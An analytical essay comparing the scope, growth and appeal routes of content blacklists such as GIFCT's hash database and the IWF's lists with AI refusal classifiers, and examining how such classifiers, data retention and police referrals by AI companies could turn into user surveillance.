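Governments began pressing internet companies to remove or block material in the 1990s, often without a law that required it, and people whose posts disappeared seldom learned who had asked. Four of these arrangements are old enough to compare: a shared list of terrorist files, a British charity that lists images of child sexual abuse, police units that refer posts to platforms, and American officials' contacts with social media companies. The points about each that bear on classifiers are who wrote the list, what it first covered, how it grew and who could appeal.

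### A shared list of terrorist files

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of hashes, which are strings of digits that identify known files but can't be turned back into them. When a member company removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other members check material on their own platforms against the database, and each company decides what to do about a match.

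Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to build the database in December 2016. McIntyre (2018), in *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom*, describes this as the main result of an EU forum in which Britain had promoted automated removal. Governments also indirectly set the first limit on what the database could contain. GIFCT (2021) explains in a review of its own rules that there is no generally agreed definition of terrorism, so the companies accepted only images and videos from organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. In practice, nearly every entry came from al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State or another group that the UN had designated.

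That boundary held for about two years. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live. He did not belong to a listed organisation, so the original rules did not cover his video. The companies made an exception for it, and the next month they wrote a procedure for future attacks. The procedure applied when recorded or livestreamed footage of a real attack showed murder or attempted murder and was spreading on members' platforms. GIFCT used it twice in the following two years. It later became part of a broader framework, which GIFCT activated seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) and the previous year's report.

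After 2021, GIFCT also accepted attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist material into its hash-sharing database. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out criteria that no longer depend on the UN list. The producer must not be a government body, the content must carry a recognisable logo or slogan, the group's ideology must have hatred at its core, and the content must call for violence.

A human rights assessment contributed a good deal to this expansion, even though civil liberties groups usually worry about longer lists. The people consulted for it widely felt that the narrow database reflected a bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacists. Relying on the UN list had kept the category stable, but it had also brought in the priorities of the governments that wrote the list.

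The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, the best-known critic of the arrangement, warned in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that unaccountable groups of companies could become as harmful to public debate as an unaccountable monopoly. If one platform removes a lawful video, its maker can post it on another, but a shared list can keep it off all the large platforms at once. In slides for a later talk, Douek objected that outsiders didn't know what was in the database, that nobody had a remedy for mistakes, and that most of the entries were labelled "glorification" of terrorism, an unclear term. GIFCT's own figures support her last objection. In July 2021, 77.2% of the hashes carried the glorification label and 0.1% concerned an imminent threat.

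GIFCT responded by promising restraint and disclosing more. Its director at the time, Nicholas Rasmussen, agreed that going too far would violate people's right to free expression (Culliford, 2021). Erin Saltman, who ran its programmes, said the group wanted to avoid "scope creep" and would not list everything from loose movements such as QAnon, according to The Verge Today. The database has grown fairly slowly, from 320,000 items in 2021 to 408,000 in 2024, the figure in GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). GIFCT has also begun to sample its hashes for errors and has asked outside researchers for advice on accuracy and transparency.

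When a platform removes a user's video, the user still has to appeal to that platform. Governments hold eight of the 20 seats on GIFCT's advisory committee, but according to the *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), GIFCT may ignore the committee's advice if it gives reasons. Anthropic, which builds refusal classifiers with governments, joined GIFCT in 2025.

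### The Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the only one of the four whose subject became narrower. British internet companies founded it in 1996 under threat of prosecution. Its analysts decide which web addresses and images go on its lists, but they take their definition of an indecent photograph of a child from a 1978 act of Parliament.

Even under that definition, the IWF made a famous mistake. In December 2008 it listed a Wikipedia article that showed the original cover of a 1976 rock album, a photograph of a naked girl. Internet providers that served most British homes blocked the page. They also routed their customers' visits to Wikipedia through a handful of shared addresses, which stopped many people from editing any article. The IWF reversed the decision after four days. In its statement, reproduced in ITPro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist*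 (2008), the IWF maintained that the image might well be illegal. Its board had removed the page from the list because the picture was so old and so widely available, though neither consideration was part of its analysts' legal test.

The IWF later asked Lord Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, to audit its work. *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation* accepted that a private body could do this job without a judge's prior approval, because speed mattered, since each new viewing harms the child again, and the courts could review the IWF's decisions afterwards. Macdonald was much less comfortable with the IWF handling obscene adult pornography, because deciding what is obscene takes fine legal judgment and the IWF had no lawyers of its own. In 2012 its analysts examined 3,320 adult images and found none potentially criminal. Macdonald advised the IWF to drop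 the category.

He also found the appeals process too weak, because the police made the final decision. He recommended giving that decision to a retired judge, who would also lead an inspection at least every two years with a human rights expert on the team. The IWF's board accepted seven of his nine recommendations at once and deferred the one on remit, according to IWF (2014). It appointed Sir Mark Hedley, a former High Court judge, to handle appeals and inspections. By mid-2017 the IWF had dropped adult pornography and hate speech from its remit. McIntyre adds that the Home Office had twice suggested adding terrorist pages to the IWF's list, and that the IWF resisted new categories largely because it feared for its reputation and budget.

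Macdonald also noticed that when the IWF's analysts could not tell whether a person in an image was under 18, they issued a removal notice only with evidence from the police or a children's charity. For the least serious class of image, they set a higher bar than the police did. Macdonald admitted that this caution would leave some images of real abuse online. Anthropic's safety margin, by contrast, errs towards blocking.

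The list's subject stayed narrow, but its uses multiplied. The IWF began with removal notices, started a blocking list in 2004, and later added a hash list and its own searches of the web. BT, the first provider to block listed pages, had designed its system so that it could not identify people who tried to open them. But in 2006, with the IWF's permission, a pilot project in 2,500 schools began reporting every such attempt to the police. In classifier policy terms, the project changed the consequence of a match while keeping the same category. McIntyre counts 12 reports to the police in ten years, of which two were false alarms and one led to a criminal charge.

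The new appeals process has been a weaker check than it looks. Nobody had used it by 2017, but the IWF hardly ever told websites that they were on the list, so the lack of appeals is little evidence that the decisions were sound. Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* also criticizes the process because the findings of appeals are not public.

### Police units that ask platforms to apply their own rules

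A referral unit is a police team that looks for objectionable posts and asks the platform to check them against its own terms of use. Since the platform makes the decision, the police need no court order. British police have had a statutory power since 2006 to serve removal notices for terrorist material, but had never used it when McIntyre wrote. Home Office guidance told them to prefer voluntary arrangements, under which they could also discuss measures the statute does not provide for, such as closing a user's account.

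Britain's counter-terrorism referral unit opened in 2010. It made 1,527 requests in its first two years and 121,151 in 2016. Google told a parliamentary committee that the unit was right about 80% of the time on YouTube. If that rate held for every platform, about 24,000 of the requests in 2016 were mistaken.

The unit also compiled a secret blacklist of foreign web pages, with about 1,000 entries by 2013. Filtering software companies first applied it in schools, libraries and other public buildings, and in 2014 the four main internet providers agreed to add it to their family filters. The filtering companies' contracts forbid them to disclose the list, and the owners of listed pages are not notified and cannot appeal.

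Europol, the EU's police agency, opened a unit on the British model in July 2015. That spring, EU leaders had asked Europol to seek the removal of material that smugglers used to attract migrants, so the unit's remit went beyond terrorism from the start. Europol argued that its referrals are no different from any citizen's reports, but a platform that wants good relations with the police would probably not see them that way.

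One case shows most clearly how such requests work. In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review every post containing "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). The police associate drill, a style of rap, with gang violence. Meta relied on background from the police in deciding that the lyrics contained a veiled threat. It removed a post on an Instagram account that promoted British music, along with 52 posts on other accounts, and its automated systems then removed the track another 112 times.

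The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions, overturned the removal in November 2022 in its *UK drill music* decision because it found too little evidence of a credible threat. The Board learned through a freedom of information request that the force had made 286 requests about drill music to social media and streaming companies between June 2021 and May 2022, and that 255 of them (89%) had led to removals. Meta's platforms received 21 of the requests and removed content in 14 cases. Meta referred the case to the Board voluntarily; users could not have done so, because Meta had made its decision through an internal route that allowed no appeal to the Board.

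### Persuasion and coercion in American law

During the Biden administration, American officials contacted platforms about posts on subjects that included COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued over these contacts. Critics call such informal pressure jawboning. The Constitution lets officials try to persuade a company to remove someone's lawful speech, but not threaten the company into removing it. The Supreme Court has drawn the line between persuasion and threats in three cases.

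*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone. In its letters, it thanked the distributors for their cooperation but also mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship even though no official had banned a book.

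*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an allegation that the head of New York's financial regulator told insurers she would overlook their violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association (NRA) could sue. It endorsed four considerations, none decisive alone, for judging such a communication: its wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood it as a threat, and whether it mentions adverse consequences. The NRA won no damages from the official, because in July 2025 an appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

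Lower courts found that the Biden administration had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing social media platforms to remove posts. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide that question. Six justices held that the plaintiffs could not keep their injunction because they had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals.

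The parties settled in March 2026. Under the *Consent Decree* from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the cybersecurity agency CISA may not threaten platforms to get protected speech removed, or "unilaterally direct or veto" the platforms' moderation decisions. They may still give companies information and call a post wrong. Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that the judge approved the settlement, which lasts ten years.

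The decree is narrower than its language about censorship suggests. It covers five platforms and only the plaintiffs' own posts. If an agency breaks it, the court can only declare the offending statement void and order it removed or retracted. The decree does not bind the White House, although the Missouri Attorney General's Office still cites a finding that the White House had pressed companies at least 22 times. The administration that signed the decree has also made its own demands. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. The developer sued in December.

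### Applying the test to a classifier category

No court seems to have applied these cases to a refusal classifier. Officials might, for example, want an AI company to block questions about how to avoid immigration agents. If a government tester only reports that the model answers such questions, the report is lawful persuasion because the company is free to do nothing. Judging by the public record, the NNSA's nuclear indicators were probably lawful for the same reason. If an official with power over the company's exports asks it to block the questions and mentions licences, the request looks like coercion on all four considerations.

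A polite request from the same official that mentioned no consequences would be harder to judge. The commission in *Bantam Books* was also polite. Since the directive of 12 June 2026, every American AI company knows that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market within hours, so a court could reasonably find that the company understood the request as a threat.

Even if a court found coercion, the government might have acted lawfully, because officials are allowed to use threats to enforce a valid law. Some of what a classifier blocks, such as detailed weapons designs, may be information the government can lawfully restrict. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers, though it does protect people's right to receive information. The argument against the government would therefore be much stronger for the immigration category than for a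 nuclear one.

Proof would be even harder. After *Murthy*, a user would have to show that the company blocked her question because of the government and not for its own reasons, and she would have little way of finding that out. The company could prove its case far more easily, but it also has the most to lose from a quarrel with its regulator.

### Which scopes stayed stable

| | GIFCT's hash list | The IWF's lists | Referral units | US officials' contacts |
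|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the list | Member companies, within GIFCT's criteria | IWF analysts, applying a statute | Police chose the posts; platforms wrote the rules | No list; officials raised posts and topics |
| First coverage | Files from groups under UN sanctions | Child sexual abuse images | Terrorist material | COVID-19 and the 2020 election, among other subjects |
| How it grew | Attack footage, manifestos, links | Fewer subjects, more uses | Far more requests; migrant smuggling at Europol | Across unrelated political subjects |
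| Who could appeal | Users, to each platform only | Anyone affected, finally to a retired judge | Users, to the platform; nobody for the blacklist | Plaintiffs who could prove the cause |

A statutory definition was not enough to keep a blacklist's scope stable, and the narrowness of the material it covered seems to have mattered more. The British police blacklist also rested on statutes, but these cover material that people are likely to understand as encouraging terrorism. Internal guidance told officials to consider the audience, so they might list a video on an extremist forum but not the same video on a news site. The IWF's analysts had an easier question to answer, and outsiders could more readily see when a proposed addition did not belong.

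Scopes also tended to stay stable where outsiders inspected the system, though it is hard to say how much inspection contributed. The IWF dropped adult pornography about three years after Macdonald advised it to, but it had taken on the extra subjects reluctantly and had a financial interest in staying small. Scopes grew where the people running the system could change the rules without legislative approval, and where the people affected were not told. A shocking event could also change a scope within weeks, as the Christchurch attack did. Four partnerships are too few to separate the effects of these causes.

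Nuclear weapons design is similar to child sexual abuse material, the IWF's subject, in that both are narrow and almost universally condemned, although outsiders cannot inspect the nuclear indicators. Cybersecurity is closer to terrorist propaganda, because in both areas whether content is harmful depends on context.

### Matching a file and judging a sentence

The comparison has limits, because a hash list recognises only things that somebody has already seen. PDQ, the main method GIFCT uses for images, shrinks a picture, turns it grey and reduces it to 256 bits. Two copies of the same picture differ in only a few bits. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. A system that accepts up to 30 differences would then practically never make a false match, because 30 is more than 12 standard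 deviations below the average.

Real pictures are less random than coin tosses, but errors are still very rare. McIntyre cites a Microsoft researcher's estimate that PhotoDNA, a similar method, makes one false match in two billion images. By comparison, Anthropic's newer classifier system flagged about one query in 2,000.

A classifier is easier to expand than a list because it has to judge sentences that nobody has written before. To cover a new movement, GIFCT has to find that movement's files and hash them one at a time, while a company can add a sentence to its classifier's policy and retrain. Mistakes in a classifier are harder to correct. The IWF undid its Wikipedia block by deleting entries from its list, but retraining a classifier to allow one question may change how it handles many others.

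A classifier can try to take account of context, but a hash list cannot, because a clip's hash is the same whether it appears in a recruitment video or a news report. A classifier is harder to inspect, though. Inspectors could read the IWF's whole blocking list, which held about 500 addresses when McIntyre wrote, but they could test only a sample of what a classifier would refuse.

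## Could a refusal classifier become a surveillance tool?

A classifier has to read a request to decide whether to refuse it. If the company also stores the text, links it to a name and tells the police, the classifier becomes part of a surveillance system. Governments have wanted similar access to telephones, messages and photographs since the 1990s. The laws and technical arrangements that provide it are called lawful access.

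### Thirty years of demands for access

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an algorithm designed by the National Security Agency. Each chip had its own key, and two government bodies each held half of it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves and listen to the calls. The administration argued that the public would get strong encryption and the police would keep their existing ability to wiretap.

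Using the chip was voluntary, so criminals could buy something else, and foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the U.S. government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that users could also keep the encryption and defeat the police access. Each chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to identify the right key, and the receiving chip checked that block with a 16-bit checksum. A random block therefore had a one in 65,536 chance of passing, and a computer could keep trying until one did. Few people bought the device, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

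Congress took another route in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build networks that let them carry out wiretap orders. The act exempted "information services" and did not require carriers to decrypt messages if they had no key. In 2004 the FBI and other agencies asked the telecommunications regulator to apply the act to the internet. In 2005, without a new vote in Congress, the regulator reinterpreted a definition in the act to cover broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. An appeals court upheld the extension in 2006.

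Critics of CALEA had warned that access built for the police would also attract intruders. In November 2024 the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecommunications companies and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain's Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple offered an optional setting under which it held no key to these backups, and it withdrew the setting from British customers rather than build a way in. British law forbids a company to reveal such an order, so Apple could not tell its customers why. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October newspapers reported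 a new order limited to British users.

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting courts or independent authorities order messaging services to scan for child abuse material, even in encrypted chats. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to limit scanning to suspects and exclude encrypted messages. In November 2025, the member states' governments agreed on a text that would let companies continue scanning voluntarily but not require it. The proposal was still not law at the end of 2025 because the Parliament and the governments had yet to agree on one version.

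The governments have a serious case. Police with a warrant can search a house, but they can't decrypt a message when only the users hold the keys. Much of what investigators know about child abuse online comes from companies that can see what their users share, and a company that encrypts everything can no longer see it. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that scanning on the user's own device could be made safe in many situations if outsiders could verify what it was set to detect. Apple had already tried to design such a scanner.

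### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced plans for a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that users uploaded to iCloud.

1. On the phone, a neural network called NeuralHash reduced each photograph to a hash, which was the same for copies that differed slightly in size or colour.
2. The phone compared the hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Encryption kept the phone and its owner from reading the list or learning whether a photograph matched.
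3. The phone attached an encrypted voucher to each upload. It held the result and a low-resolution copy of the picture.
4. Apple could open the matching vouchers only when an account had about 30 of them. Each matching voucher carried one piece of the key, and fewer than 30 pieces revealed nothing.
5. An Apple employee then looked at the copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports.

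The threshold of 30 matches was the main protection for innocent users. Apple found three false matches when it tested 100 million ordinary photographs, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of at least one false match. If one match were enough to flag an account, the system would wrongly flag about a million out of 100 million such users. The chance that any of them would have 30 independent false matches is practically zero. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

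That calculation covers accidental matches, not attacks or changes to the list. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made pairs of unrelated images with the same hash. Apple said it would run a second, secret hash on its servers before anyone looked at a picture.

Apple's rule was that a hash counted only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, not under the control of the same government, had each submitted it. If one government had added a photograph of a banned leaflet, its hash would not have counted, because no foreign organisation would have listed the same picture. Apple also promised to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that users could check that every phone had the same list. Nuclear indicators that come only from one agency, the NNSA, would fail the two-jurisdiction rule.

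The rule protected users only as long as Apple kept it. Two governments could cooperate, or a country with a large market could pass a law requiring Apple to accept its national list. Apple said it would refuse such demands. More than 90 civil society groups asked it to abandon the plan, and it postponed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the system in December 2022. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy, explained why in a letter the following year. He wrote that scanning everyone's private files would create new targets for data thieves, and he accepted the critics' argument that a tool that searches for one kind of content would invite demands to search for others.

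### Whoever controls the list controls the search

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen computer scientists, including Hal Abelson and Ross Anderson, argued that a phone scanner built to find child abuse images could be used to search for other material. A hash matcher compares an image's hash with a list of hashes, so it would find a satirical cartoon just as efficiently if someone added the cartoon's hash. Only policy limits the search to abuse images, and a government can change that policy without users having a good way of noticing. The scientists also objected that scanning on the device reaches material its owner never chose to share, and that a scanner on every phone gives attackers something new to exploit.

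Only part of this carries over to AI classifiers. A chatbot has to process a conversation in readable form to answer it, and the main commercial models do this on servers that the company controls or rents. A classifier on those servers doesn't make any conversation readable that wasn't already, so the server is the first privacy concern.

The argument about changing the list applies more strongly to classifiers, because a classifier can look for a subject, such as plans to attend a banned demonstration, not only copies of known files. Redirecting a classifier can be quick. The operator of gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the policy, and Anthropic retrained its cyber classifier within about two weeks in June 2026. Neither classifier has an equivalent of Apple's two-jurisdiction rule or its published fingerprint, and no mathematical safeguard prevents a company from opening a file after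 one match.

A company that keeps a month of chats can run a new classifier over all of them and find people who wrote about a subject before anyone had decided to look for it. Apple's phones, by contrast, would have checked photographs against the list in use at the time.

A refusal classifier adds little to a company's technical ability to monitor its users, because a company that holds readable logs can already search them with any language model. A government that wanted to search for dissidents would not need to start from a tool built to stop people from making nerve gas. But once a company has trained classifiers, a review team and a contact at the police, it can no longer tell a government that it has no monitoring system, only that it does not use the one it has to search for dissidents.

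### How a flag becomes a police report

OpenAI has described the path from flag to police referral in most detail. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it says that automated systems, including classifiers, blocklists and models that reason about a conversation, look for signs that a user has broken the rules. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that scores the risk against set criteria. If the investigators see an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's account describes no appeal against a referral, and a suspect may learn of the referral only when officers arrive.

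These flags come from systems that monitor for violence, which are separate from the classifiers that block questions about pathogens or malware. But the two kinds of system work similarly, and the violence flags show what a company can do with a flag.

Anthropic reports users too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from August and September. In the first, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company informed the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned him. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking. Police had not arrested him when the newspaper reported the case in early September. In the second, a Florida woman wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested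 her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the arrest. The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

The arrest report describes an automated flag followed by human review, though Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the case. Brinsa objects that the company's policies specify what it may do but not who decides, how fast or by what threshold. He doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet. The delay in San Francisco somewhat supports his complaint. Nearly four days was a long time to wait if the threat was imminent, and the ground for calling the police is less clear if it wasn't.

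OpenAI's cases have also had varied outcomes. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had owned no guns. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over chats about killing his son, which OpenAI had sent to the FBI and the FBI had forwarded to the Brazilian government. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which could matter a great deal if the chatbot had encouraged him or responded as if the exchange were fiction.

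Rijo (2026), who describes the Brazilian case in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI published its headline figure without saying which countries received the referrals, how many led to an arrest or how the number compared with earlier quarters. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to particular statistics.

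A hypothetical example shows why staff review matters so much. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a quarter and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would send reviewers 900 real cases and about 50,000 false ones. If the reviewers cleared 99% of the false cases, they would still refer 500 innocent people to the police, more than twice OpenAI's reported total for the quarter. So the reviewers must be stricter than that, the flags must be more accurate, or most plans must go unreported.

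### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account, closed it and considered calling the police, but decided not to because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police published the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account. *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* (Shankar, 2026) reports the company's promises of reform.

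O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before her letter, which would be after the ban but probably before the shooting. Under the new criteria, a user need not mention a target, a weapon or a time for the company to see a risk, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with hard cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June account if it found it today. But The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* presents the looser criteria as a plan made after the attack.

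OpenAI made the letter's new commitments two days after a meeting with four ministers. It agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, as the ministers had requested, to keep revising its referral criteria with the government, and to get better at catching banned users who return. It also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence. Elected officials therefore influenced two of the six decisions in a classifier policy, the threshold for a flag and its consequence, but did not change the list of what OpenAI prohibits.

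The looser criteria are hard to reconcile with the standard of imminent risk. A risk is imminent if something is about to happen, and a conversation without a target, a means or a date gives little evidence of that. Reviewers will have to rely more on tone and pattern, which they are more likely to misjudge. Few people would defend the old rule after eight deaths. But staff in June 2025 did not know which of their alarming accounts belonged to a killer, and a rule loose enough to catch that account will also catch many people who would never have hurt anybody.

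Companies have much more to fear from failing to report a user than from reporting one by mistake. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes seven lawsuits against OpenAI by victims' families. The Florida Attorney General says state prosecutors demanded the company's internal policies and training materials on users who threaten others. By contrast, someone a company wrongly reports may never find out why the police came.

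On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause accounts after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The same day, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had gone to court against the provincial privacy commissioner, who wants documents about the case that might show how the reviewers reached their decision.

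A Canadian bill would require chatbot services to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Neilson writes for a civil liberties group that Canadians would then do best to assume that someone is monitoring their conversations. That is already a sensible assumption, and if companies had to publish their thresholds, Canadians would at least know what the monitors look for.

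OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. It does alert parents in rare cases when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. A company can therefore monitor conversations for a subject and still decide not to report them to the police.

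### When the law requires a report

American law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, but doesn't require the provider to look for it. OpenAI says that NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) says it made 15,079 in the same period, most of them after a hash match, but 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises uncatalogued images. In this one category, a classifier's flags already lead to legally required reports. Few people object, because the images themselves are illegal, whereas questions about malware are usually legal.

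If Congress imposed a similar duty for questions about weapons, the duty might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government and people acting for it, but not by a company acting on its own account. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court held that NCMEC counted as part of the government, or at least as its agent, when it opened a man's email. Defence lawyers could make a similar argument about a company that searched its users' chats with indicators written by a federal agency and reported what it found. The argument appears to be untested, but it gives prosecutors, as well as privacy campaigners, a reason to oppose using jointly built classifiers for criminal referrals.

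### Demands for logs

The police can also ask the company for user data. Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, unless it believes that quick disclosure could prevent death or physical harm. It tells the user about the request unless it believes the law forbids that. The table shows the number of government requests, with the number that led to disclosure in brackets where the companies report it.

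| Type of request | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and email | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
| Content of conversations | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
| Emergency | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 |

The older figures come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's half-yearly reports. Requests to OpenAI rose from 309 to 794 in six months, which is fast growth, but from a low base for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data for 29 accounts while an agency sought a warrant. American law allows Anthropic to report national security demands only in broad bands, and it reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

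OpenAI volunteered more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter, while governments requested the content of conversations 146 times in the preceding six months. The periods differ, and a referral may itself lead to a warrant, but the company now probably reports conversations to the police more often than the police request them.

A legal demand can cover anything a company has kept, including conversations that every classifier passed as harmless. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, so even a private lawsuit can make a company keep chats for longer.

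### What would need a new category

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule shows how much can change while the categories stay the same. Anthropic already stored consumer chats. The June 2026 rule affected organisations that had paid for zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed their text and then discarded it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may read it when a system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

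The company deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A false positive can therefore deny a user an answer and also keep her conversation on file for longer than 30 days.

Surveillance also requires knowing who the flagged user is. Most accounts already have an email address attached, and often a payment card. From 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy also provides for biometric identity checks on consumer accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Such checks could let a company give real security researchers more freedom, but they also make it much easier to identify flagged users.

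| Step | New category needed? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Store flagged conversations | No | A retention rule |
| Let staff read them | No | An access rule |
| Link them to a verified person | No | Account requirements |
| Report them to the police | No | A referral rule |
| Hand over logs on demand | No, and no flag either | A valid legal demand |
| Search old logs for a new subject | Yes | New policy text, or new training |
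| Flag lawful political activity | Yes | New policy text, or new training |

The first five steps turn an existing classifier into a means of watching people who ask about hacking or disease, yet a reader of Anthropic's July list of cyber categories would see no difference. Only the last two steps would appear in a published specification, and only if the company kept it current. Public argument about AI and surveillance tends to concern the last kind of change, as did Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, but the less visible changes have already happened.

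### Designs that limit the damage

A system can act on what it detects without reporting it to anyone. Apple announced one such feature in 2021 and later released it. On a child's phone, the software checks pictures received by message for nudity, blurs any it flags and offers help. Apple had also planned to notify the parents of younger children, but it dropped that part before release because critics warned that it could expose some children to abuse at home. The feature still looked for the same content, but it became much less intrusive because Apple changed what happened after a match.

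For business customers, Anthropic has tried to detect misuse without holding the records itself. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement for the 30-day retention rule, which many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept. Anthropic worked on the replacement with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's systems scan a rolling window of that activity for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. They send flags to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The company planned to make this broadly available in the autumn of 2026, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention until it was ready.

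OpenAI introduced a similar scheme a month earlier, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* calls it Private Safety Processing.

Moving the records would probably change who receives a legal demand. An investigator who wants a bank's conversations would have to go to the bank, which has lawyers and a reason to resist, and Anthropic would have much less to hand over. The move would also remove the easiest route to a referral, because Anthropic's reviewers would no longer see the text.

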